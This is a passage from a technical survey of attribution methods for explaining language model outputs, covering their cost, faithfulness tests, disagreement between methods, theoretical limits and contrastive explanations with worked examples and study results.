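All these methods hold the reasoning text fixed. To see whether a sentence changes the reasoning that follows, practitioners must let the model continue without it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this with 100 continuations for each sentence, comparing the final answers after the original sentence with those after a sentence of different meaning. The most influential sentences were typically those in which the model made a plan or backtracked. A chain of 50 sentences would need about 5,000 continuations,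 so the technique suits a close study of a few failures.

In products that call tools over several turns, the cause of an error may be several messages back. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence from turn to turn and lets the user choose which method scores each turn.

### Cost and access

The table is based on a 1,000-token prompt with 40 sentences and a fixed output, which is either one token or a whole answer. A forward pass computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass computes gradients or relevance.

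| Method | Access | Work | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, tokens | Log-probabilities of a fixed output | 1,001 forward passes | No fixed total |
| Leave-one-out, sentences | Same | 41 forward passes | No fixed total |
| Shapley values, tokens, 50 random orders | Same | About 50,000 forward passes | Full prompt minus empty prompt |
| C-LIME, sentences | Same, or text only | 200–400 forward passes, or as many new outputs | No fixed total |
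| ContextCite, sentences | Log-probabilities of a fixed output | 32 or more forward passes | No fixed total |
| Gradient times input | Weights | 1 forward, 1 backward | No fixed total |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | Weights | 50 forward, 50 backward | Real input minus baseline, approximately |
| Attention weights | Weights | 1 forward | 1, with no signs |
| AttnLRP | Weights and rules for each layer type | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | The logit, approximately |
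| DecompX | Weights and special code | 1 forward, with up to 1,000 vectors per position | The class score |
| DeltaTrace | Weights and special code | 2 forward, 1 modified backward | Original minus masked prompt |

Deleting the tokens of this prompt one at a time means sending about a million tokens to the model. Deleting sentences instead takes about 40,000, so it is a sensible first step for anyone who pays by the token. With an open model, gradient times input takes little enough compute to run on every logged error, and the highest-scoring words can then be checked by erasure.

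### Software

Captum is a general attribution library for PyTorch, the framework that most open language models use. It includes gradient methods, integrated gradients, erasure, LIME and Shapley methods. Its version of LIME for generated text lets users define their own units, such as sentences, but requires the model's output probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found Captum's Shapley methods slow and couldn't use its LIME with Flan-T5-Large, an encoder-decoder model. Their code for MExGen is part of IBM's ICX360 toolkit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues have also released their code for ContextCite.

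Inseq, a library built for text-generation models, produces the table of output tokens against input tokens described above. It works well with sentence-level tools. In *What Really Counts?*, Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025) used ContextCite to score reasoning steps and Inseq to score tokens in a small Qwen2.5 model. Google's Learning Interpretability Tool is a browser interface for inspecting and editing examples and viewing attribution scores.

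New model architectures can break any of these tools, so the date of the last release and the list of supported models are worth checking before a team commits to one. A short trial is more informative. The team can run the tool on a ten-token prompt, delete each token by hand, and compare the signs of the largest scores with the effects of deletion. For integrated gradients, the team can also check that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the prompt and its output for the baseline. A mismatch may mean too few interpolation points, the wrong output position, or a special token added by the software.

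## Testing whether attribution scores are faithful

Different attribution methods often give the same prompt different scores, and in ordinary use nobody knows which scores are right. Practitioners can still test a method by deleting the words it ranks highest and checking whether the output changes, by replacing the model's weights with random numbers and checking whether the scores change, or by training a model on data with a planted pattern and checking whether the method finds it. Asking people whether the scores make sense would measure only plausibility, not whether the scores reflect how the model produced its output.

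### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

If the highest-scoring words produced an output, deleting them should make that output much less likely, and keeping only those words should leave it about as likely as before. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, measured both effects:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

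Here x is the prompt, y is the output and r is the set of highest-scoring words. In the cabinet example, deleting "cabinet" lowers the probability of "is" from 0.45 to 0.10, so the comprehensiveness of "cabinet" is 0.35. If a prompt containing only "cabinet" gives "is" a probability of 0.15, the sufficiency is 0.30. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. In this example, "cabinet" mattered a great deal, but the model's preference for "is" also depended on other words.

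Comprehensiveness can be negative. Deleting "keys" raises the probability of "is" to 0.70, so a method that ranked "keys" as the most important token for "is" would score −0.25.

Plain probabilities don't work well for long answers, because the exact wording of a long answer may have a probability of only one in a billion, and no deletion can lower it by more than that. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead measure the drop in the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The two scales can rank the same deletions differently. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.60 is the same 0.35 drop as for "cabinet", but the log-probability falls by only 0.46, compared with 1.50 for "cabinet".

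### Deletion curves and random deletion

Both measures depend on how many words r contains. A deletion curve covers several sizes:

1. Rank the prompt's tokens from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, each time starting from the full prompt, and record how far the probability of the original output falls.
3. Average the drops. With B deletion levels, where r_k is the set of tokens deleted at level k and r_0 is empty, the average is

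$$\frac{1}{B+1}\sum_{k=0}^{B}\bigl[p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus r_k})\bigr]$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the tokens in random order. DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random runs.
5. Do this for many prompts and compare the averages.

The random runs are necessary because deleting half of any prompt usually changes the output. The table shows invented drops in probability for one prompt.

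| Order of deletion | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By attribution score | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

At 50% the two orders are fairly close, and most of the evidence for the method comes from the smaller deletions.

DeYoung and colleagues compared three kinds of scores on classifiers that combined BERT with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The table gives the average comprehensiveness on four of the datasets.

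| Scores | Film reviews | Fact checking (FEVER) | Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | Logical inference (e-SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

LIME did best on all four. Attention weights barely beat random scores on fact checking, and on e-SNLI their sufficiency was worse than random (0.583 against 0.487 for random scores). On film reviews, however, attention agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence, so choosing a method by human agreement would have meant choosing the least faithful of the three.

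The test somewhat favours LIME because LIME fits its scores to the effects of deleting words, which the test also measures. Leave-one-out has the same advantage.

### The objection to deleting words

The main objection to these tests is that deleting words produces text unlike the model's training data. The output may then change because evidence was removed or because the model behaves erratically on broken text. For example, part of the 0.35 for "cabinet" arises because the deletion leaves the sentence unfinished.

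Comparing an attribution method with random deletion is not a sufficient test of faithfulness, because some deletions damage a sentence more than others. Deleting all the nouns in a prompt might beat random deletion, even though that choice uses no information about the model. Practitioners can check for this by also requiring the method to beat a ranking that ignores the model, such as nouns first or rarest words first.

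Retraining the model is a more thorough test. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers delete the top-ranked features from the data, train a new model on what remains and measure how much accuracy drops. The shortened texts are normal input for the new model because it was trained on texts like them. But it may learn to use evidence that the original ignored, so a small drop doesn't prove that the deleted words were unimportant to the original. Retraining is also far too expensive for most language models, and customers of a closed model can't do it at all.

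*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a testing toolkit for text classifiers, uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly blank out parts of a token's representation according to its score instead of deleting the whole token. It does this because earlier work found that complete deletion measures faithfulness inaccurately. Soft blanking changes the input less, but a partly blanked representation still doesn't correspond to any real word.

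For a single important error, replacing a word with a natural alternative, such as "cabinets" for "cabinet", is often the best way to check an attribution. For long prompts, deleting whole sentences leaves the remaining sentences intact, although a later sentence may refer to something that was deleted.

### Planting a shortcut

Another way to avoid the objection is to create a model whose reasons are known in advance. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) does this by planting shortcuts, which are simple rules that let a classifier predict the label without understanding the text.

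1. Choose a rule. In the simplest one, a made-up token determines the label. In a harder one, the token counts only if a second made-up token is also present. In a third, two tokens determine the label by their order.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule. The new examples made each dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
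4. Test both on examples that all contain the shortcut. The model trained with the shortcut should get nearly everything right, and the other should do no better than chance. In the experiment, accuracy was at least 99.7% with the shortcut and 50% without it.
5. Run the attribution method on the model that learned the shortcut. If the rule uses k tokens, calculate the share of them that appear among the k highest-scoring tokens. This is the method's precision.

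For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also put single shortcut tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels. Otherwise the model might have treated every text with a made-up token as unusual, which would have brought back the problem with deleted words.

They tested BERT and an LSTM on two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments. The three datasets and three rules give nine precision figures for each method on each model. The table shows their averages, calculated from the published figures.

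| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | – | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Scoring tokens by the length of the gradient vector was almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it missed nearly half the planted tokens in two-token rules. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. A published ranking of attribution methods for one architecture is therefore a poor guide to how they will perform on another.

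Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of the gradient vector instead of its length lowered precision on BERT from 0.98 to 0.42. Changing the baseline in integrated gradients made a large difference, but increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little. LIME improved when the number of samples rose from 100 to 1,000, but hardly improved beyond that.

The results also support the objection to deletion. LIME can delete a word or replace it with either BERT's mask token or the token for unknown words, and deletion did worse on average than replacement. For one two-token rule on short film reviews, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the models handled the unknown-word token better because it appeared during training on the task, while the mask token did not.

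A method that did well on an easy rule could do badly on a harder one. On the longer film reviews, gradient times input found all the shortcut tokens in the LSTM when the rule used one token, but only 35% of them when the rule needed a second. The study trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

A practitioner can test an attribution method without training a model by planting evidence in a prompt. For example, they can include "Refunds take 17 working days" as one of 40 policy sentences and ask how long refunds take. If the model answers "17", but no longer does when that sentence is removed, the method should rank the sentence first. Liang and colleagues' test with facts hidden in long texts is similar. Copying a number is an easy case, so the test should also include questions that need two planted sentences.

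### Randomising the model's weights

Attribution scores should depend on what the model has learned. If they stay the same after someone destroys that knowledge, they can't explain the model's behaviour. Testing this on an open model takes four steps.

1. Compute scores for a fixed output on a set of long prompts.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers of a similar size, and compute the scores again for the same output.
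3. Continue down through the layers until the whole model, including the embeddings, is random.
4. After each step, compare the new ranking of the n tokens with the original one by Spearman's rank correlation, where d_i is the difference between token i's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose randomizing the model's weights swaps the second- and third-ranked tokens in "The keys to the cabinet" and leaves the other three ranks unchanged. The sum of d² is then 2, and ρ = 0.9. Such a high correlation over many long prompts would mean that the scores reflect something other than what the model learned, such as word position. With gradient times input, some of the ranking may survive until the embeddings are randomized, because the formula includes the embedding.

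A low correlation is weaker evidence, because scores drawn at random each time would also have a correlation near zero. The test can therefore show that a method is bad, but not that it is good. For leave-one-out, the test mainly checks that the code is correct, because the method measures how removing part of the input changes the output of whichever model it runs.

### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods applied to the same output will probably disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

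The interviewees paid most attention to the top five or ten features. Most thought two methods disagreed if they chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them different signs. All but one said the raw values were not comparable, because methods calculate them on different scales.

Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

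$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those that match in both. The other two measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs in the same order, compare how the methods order features that the user selects. Suppose two methods rank "cabinet" first and "keys" second, but their scores for "keys" have opposite signs. For k = 2, feature agreement and rank agreement are both 1, while sign agreement and signed rank agreement are 0.5. A practitioner who looked only at the ranking would miss that the methods disagree about whether "keys" favoured the mistake.

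For text, the researchers used an LSTM that sorted news into topics. They compared the 11 words each method ranked highest in each item, about a quarter of the item's length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is very strict, since two random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02. Feature agreement was higher. Gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, compared with 25% for two random rankings. Gradient methods generally agreed more with each other than with LIME or SHAP.

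The researchers then showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for a model that predicted whether US defendants would reoffend. (The paper gives the number as 24 in one place.) Participants saw some disagreement in 96% of cases and said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements involving it. But in 86% of responses about resolving disagreements, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

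Two attribution methods can disagree and both be right. Leave-one-out and Shapley values scored the two duplicate refund passages differently because leave-one-out measured the effect of losing a single passage, while Shapley values divided the effect of the pair between the two passages.

Agreement between attribution methods doesn't guarantee that their scores are faithful. In the experiment by Bastings and colleagues, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had identical precision on BERT for every dataset and rule, and both missed more than half the planted tokens. Methods with similar formulas tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence.

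*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more about them. This could make explanations more consistent, but it changes the model and doesn't show that the shared explanation is faithful. For an existing model, it is more useful to test the methods' conflicting predictions. If one method gives "keys" a positive score and another a negative one, the practitioner can replace "keys" with "key" and see whether the probability of "is" rises or falls.

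### What scores that add up cannot reveal

Some failures persist even with good settings. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods with two properties that both SHAP and integrated gradients have. The first is completeness, which means the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. The second is linearity, which means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

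Suppose a feature has the value 2, its baseline is 0, and someone wants to know whether raising it slightly would raise the output. Consider two models:

- Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real value, and keeps rising.
- Model B's output rises from 0 to 3 halfway along, falls to 1 at the real value, and keeps falling.

Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, because both outputs change by 1 overall. But raising the feature increases A's output and decreases B's, so nobody can tell from the score alone which way the output will move. The same argument applies to models with many features because, by linearity, adding functions of other features leaves this feature's score at 1.

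The proof needs two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range the question is about, which leaves room for the model's output to bend in between. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to include such bends, as moderately large neural networks are. Under these assumptions, any rule for detecting a behaviour from the feature's score satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

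Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. Each is calculated for the model where it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and trained models might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding the features to which the output was sensitive. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The experiments didn't include text.

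Despite the theorem, attribution works for linear models, and a gradient correctly describes a small enough change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on many changed inputs. Replacing a word usually counts as a larger change, so it is better to make the replacement and run the model than to rely on the score.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument relies on there being several equally good models that use the features differently. The paper's examples are decision-tree methods and a form of linear regression, so its practical importance for language models is unclear.

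### Transformers and additive scores

Attribution scores can also mislead when people treat them as amounts to subtract. In an additive model, where every token contributes a fixed amount, deleting "cabinet", with a score of 1.50, and another word, with a score of 0.40, would lower the log-probability by 1.90. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers can't represent such models, except in trivial cases.

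The proof considers a prompt that repeats one word. Suppose an additive model adds 1.5 to a review's positive score for each "perfect", giving 1.5 for one copy, 3.0 for two and 4.5 for three. In a transformer without information about word positions, every copy has the same value vector. The attention weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of the value vectors is that same vector, however many copies there are. The later steps therefore receive the same input and produce the same output. The same argument applies to every layer, so adding layers doesn't change the result.

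Real transformers have information about positions, which could in theory let them tell the prompts apart. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't use it to recover additive behaviour for all possible texts. They tested this by training unmodified transformers on artificial data that followed an additive rule. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant when the researchers repeated the word "perfect", while simple networks without attention learned the rule fairly well.

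Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token a value v and an importance s, and calculates the output as a weighted average:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose "perfect" has a value of 1.5 and an importance of 2, and "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of 0. Together they give 0.88 × 1.5 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 1.38. "The" is mildly positive alone but makes little difference beside "perfect", and a single score can't express both facts. In tests that deleted up to ten random words from a review, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the next best method. But it can't explain outputs that depend on word order, because its formula ignores order.

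Additive scores can still be useful for ranking words despite the proof. In a deletion test on film reviews, SHAP and the best version of SLALOM both averaged 0.032 over three models (lower is better). An additive formula may also be accurate enough for small changes to one prompt, even though it can't describe the model on every prompt. Practitioners can check this by deleting the two or three highest-scoring pieces together and comparing the measured change with the sum of their scores.

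### How newer comparisons change the ranking

The older tests suggested using LIME or, for BERT, the length of the gradient vector. The deletion test by Leemann and colleagues already gives a different order:

| Model | SHAP | LRP | LIME | Integrated gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.557 | 0.611 |
| GPT-2 | 0.042 | 0.069 | 0.230 | 0.454 | 0.493 |

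Gradients came last for BERT, although they had found almost every planted shortcut in the experiment by Bastings and colleagues. The length of a gradient vector has no sign, so it can't separate words that favour the prediction from words that count against it. A method needs to make that distinction in a deletion test, but not to find a planted token. Other differences in how the researchers calculated the scores may also have contributed to the different results.

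LIME's lead also disappeared on GPT-2, the only decoder-only model of the two. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods on larger models that generate text. In their deletion test, higher values are better. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
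| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

The first three methods again had similar scores. PartitionSHAP did worse, even though the researchers allowed it at least as many model runs as the others. It groups tokens into spans by its own rules, while the other three methods used sentences, phrases and words. PartitionSHAP scored best in one of the study's eight comparisons, on news summaries by Flan-UL2. In a separate test with the same text units and number of runs, C-LIME scored better than the standard LIME in the Captum library.

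For generative models, sensible text units and a suitable sampling plan may matter more than the choice between LIME and SHAP. The study compared only deletion-based methods and the models' own rankings, so it doesn't show whether gradients or relevance propagation would do better. Attention weights remain unpredictable, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed.

Recent tests on classifiers haven't found a method that is best overall either. Dhaini and colleagues compared eight methods on film reviews, using XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. DeepLIFT, which traces differences in activations from a baseline, had the best overall faithfulness scores. SHAP's scores best matched the words people had marked, and integrated gradients gave the most concise explanations.

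Practitioners' impressions are a poor substitute for these tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed highlighted news articles and their summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners. 57% thought scores based on BERTScore, which compares only the generated texts, explained the summary better, and 35% preferred scores based on the model's log-probabilities. Log-probabilities had given more reliable results in the automated tests. The practitioners also judged C-LIME more faithful than L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally well in those tests.

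## Explaining why the model chose one output over another

When a model writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the scores in the previous two sections explain that choice without referring to "are", the correct word. According to *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (2021), Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences showed that people explain their decisions to each other by answering "why this rather than that?", though they may leave the alternative unstated. Miller also argued that such explanations take less work because they list only the causes that separate an event from one alternative, rather than every cause.

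Another reason to name the alternative word when explaining a language model's choice is that an ordinary attribution score mixes the evidence for the chosen word's part of speech, number, tense and meaning. The model has to determine all of these together to choose a word.

### The calculation

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, keep the usual attribution methods but change the quantity they explain. Instead of the score of one token, they explain the difference between the logits of the target t and the foil f:

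$$D(x) = z_t(x) - z_f(x) = \ln\frac{p_t}{p_f}$$

D comes out the same from logits and from log-probabilities. Yin and Neubig adapt three methods to it, where e_i is the embedding of input token i:

$$S_{\text{norm}} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial D}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_1, \qquad S_{\text{grad}\times\text{input}} = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial e_i}, \qquad S_{\text{erasure}} = D(x) - D(x_{\setminus i})$$

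The gradient norm has no sign, so it can't show which of the two outputs a word favoured. Each of the other two scores equals the ordinary score for the target minus the ordinary score for the foil, so a practitioner who already has both ordinary scores can just subtract them.

The table adds invented probabilities for "are" to the earlier erasure example.

| Deleted word | p("is") | p("are") | Score for "is" | Score for "are" | "is" against "are" |
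|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | 0.40 | | | |
| cabinet | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.50 | −0.49 | 1.99 |
| keys | 0.70 | 0.12 | −0.44 | 1.20 | −1.65 |
| The (first word) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

For "cabinet", D is ln(0.45/0.40) = 0.12 with the word and ln(0.10/0.65) = −1.87 without it, which gives a score of 1.99. (The last column is calculated from unrounded values, so it can be 0.01 off from what the two columns before it give.) Including "cabinet" multiplies the odds of "is" against "are" by about 7.3. Including "keys" favours "are" almost as strongly.

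The ordinary score of "The" is 0.41, close in size to the −0.44 for "keys". Its contrastive score is only 0.01, because the word supports both verbs about equally.

The contrast also deals with the earlier problem that deleting "cabinet" makes any verb unlikely. Suppose the deletion lowered the two probabilities to 0.001 and 0.0065. The ordinary score of "cabinet" would rise from 1.50 to 6.11, but the contrastive score would still be 1.99.

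An ordinary explanation of a log-probability already contains a hidden contrast. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_t}{\partial e_i} = \sum_{j} p_j\, \frac{\partial (z_t - z_j)}{\partial e_i}$$

The ordinary gradient is therefore an average of the contrasts with every other token in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, "are" has 0.40 of the 0.55 probability not assigned to "is", so its contrast dominates the average. If the alternative of interest has a probability of only 0.02, its contrast has almost no effect on the average, and the practitioner has to specify that token explicitly to see the contrast.

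### Tests on grammar

Yin and Neubig tested their scores on BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". They wrote rules to find the deciding word, here "teenagers", and checked how highly each method ranked it, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the deciding word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

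| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.58 | | 0.59 | |

Every contrastive version did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart. The sentences are short, so random scores also did fairly well, and the ordinary gradient methods did no better than random.

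These averages combine large gains with large losses. One set of sentences poses the same difficulty as the cabinet example. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", a plural noun stands between the singular subject and the verb. On this set, Yin and Neubig found that the contrast raised the score of gradient times input on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.63. When the deciding word came immediately before the choice, as in "this mouse" against "this mice", the contrast lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.51. Ordinary gradient times input often ranks the last word before the prediction first, and in these sentences that word is the correct answer. In most of their comparisons, the contrast helped more when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

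The evidence for contrastive explanations is weakest for the model's mistakes, which practitioners most want to explain. On sentences where GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, adding the contrast raised the score for gradient times input from 0.55 to 0.64 but left the score for erasure at 0.55. Contrastive erasure did worse than ordinary erasure on the number of words a reader would check before reaching the deciding one (1.71 against 1.30).

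The test may also work poorly when the model makes a mistake. It rewards a method for pointing to the word that should have determined the output, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A faithful explanation of why the model wrote "is" instead of "are" ranks "keys" last, since that word pushed the model toward "are".

### Whether people could predict the model's choice

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 would prefer. They used 20 pairs of easily confused words, including "is" and "are". Each student worked on ten pairs, with 40 sentences for each, and saw either no explanation or one of four kinds. GPT-2 preferred the wrong word in half the sentences, so students couldn't do well just by picking the correct word.

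| Explanation | Correct predictions | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrast raised overall accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.050, right at the usual significance threshold). If the 4,000 predictions were split evenly among the five conditions, that is about 12 more correct predictions out of 800. When GPT-2 was wrong, none of the explanations raised the students' accuracy much above the 50% expected from guessing.

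It is also unclear when the contrast helped. Going by the percentages, it seems to have helped when GPT-2 was wrong. But in the researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between students and between word pairs, there was a gain of 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and no significant change when it was wrong.

Students' opinions of the explanations improved much more than their accuracy. They rated 64.9% of contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 46.5% of ordinary ones, for the same gain of 1.5 points in accuracy. A product team that asked only whether people found the explanations useful would have greatly overestimated the benefit. Students made most of their errors on sentences in which no word favoured either option, so no attribution method could have pointed to evidence for the answer. "Son" and "brother" was among the hardest pairs.

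### Tasks with only a few possible answers

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, questioned whether people explain contrastively. They gave annotators 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. Some annotators marked the words that showed why a person was, for example, a nurse, and others marked the words that showed why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Three people annotated each biography in each version of the task.

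Naming the alternative halved the number of marked words, from eight to four on average. Annotators who had answered different questions still agreed on which words to mark about as much as annotators who had answered the same one. The researchers then computed ordinary and contrastive scores for RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 models they had trained to name the occupation. Both kinds of score matched the human choices about equally well. In most comparisons, agreement differed by at most 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain in a contrastive way.

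That conclusion is compatible with a weaker form of Miller's claim, that people have an alternative in mind without stating it. In one surgeon's biography, annotators marked "medical degree" when the question named no alternative, but not when it named another medical occupation. A medical degree distinguishes a surgeon from most people, but not from a physician. The annotators also knew the right occupation from the start, so the experiment shows how people justify an answer they were given, which may differ from how they reach one.

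The comparison between ordinary and contrastive model scores matters more for practitioners. On the biographies, the rank correlation between the two was 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. On film reviews with only two labels, the two kinds of score were practically identical. For gradients of log-probabilities, this follows from the averaging formula above, because with two labels the only foil gets all the weight.

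Eberle and colleagues think contrastive explanations are most useful for models like T5, which write their answers as text instead of choosing from a short list of labels. They also found that contrastive and non-contrastive scores were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer. Naming a foil should therefore change the explanation little for a confident classifier with three labels, and more for a text generator that nearly produced a different output.

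### Choosing the foil

The same word can have several correct explanations, depending on the foil. In Yin and Neubig's example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An explanation without a foil attributes this mostly to "from", which must be followed by a verb ending in "-ing". When the foil is "crying", the most important word is "dog", and when the foil is "walking", it is "stop".

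A useful foil differs from the target in the property that is wrong and in as little else as possible. For the agreement error, that foil is "are". Using "in" would instead explain why the model wrote a verb at all. The model's second most probable token is not always a suitable foil either. If a model writes "five working days" and the second most probable token after "five" is "business", the contrast explains only a stylistic preference.

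The exact choice of foil, the alternative word the output is compared with, matters less once the foil has the right property. Yin and Neubig computed 800 million contrastive explanations for GPT-2 and grouped foils whose explanations were similar. The groups often matched grammatical categories. For the singular noun "page", one group consisted of plural nouns such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors", which have little else in common.

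Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, give a procedure for real failures, which they used on small open models from the Qwen3 family:

1. Find the first token at which the output leaves the path to a correct answer. Four large language models each proposed a token, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed.
2. Look at the ten most probable tokens at that position and take the highest-ranked one that would lead to a better answer. If there is none, look at the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and as a last resort choose a token by hand.
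3. Put the foil in place of the wrong token and let the model continue. If the answer doesn't recover, discard the pair.
4. Discard the pair if the two logits differ by 1 or less. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Differences in numerical precision alone can shift a logit gap by about 0.5.

The third step prevents the common mistake of explaining a token that made no difference to the outcome. The fourth step would exclude the cabinet example, where the logits differ by only 0.12. A practitioner can still compute the scores for such a near-tie, but the same model might have written "are" on different hardware.

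The first wrong token can look trivial. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code model that passes a function a parameter called "loop", which a new release of the library has removed. The mistake begins one token before "loop", where the model writes a comma instead of a closing bracket. Another argument has to follow the comma, so the contrast should start at the comma rather than at "loop".

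To see how much the foil affected their results, Tan and colleagues tried three other foils for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that contributed most to the error stayed the same. Trying a second foil takes little extra work, and tokens that rank near the top with both foils are safer to act on.

### What the method found in real failures

Tan and colleagues applied this procedure to 926 wrong answers on four benchmarks. They used AttnLRP, a relevance propagation method, to attribute the logit difference to the prompt.

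| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
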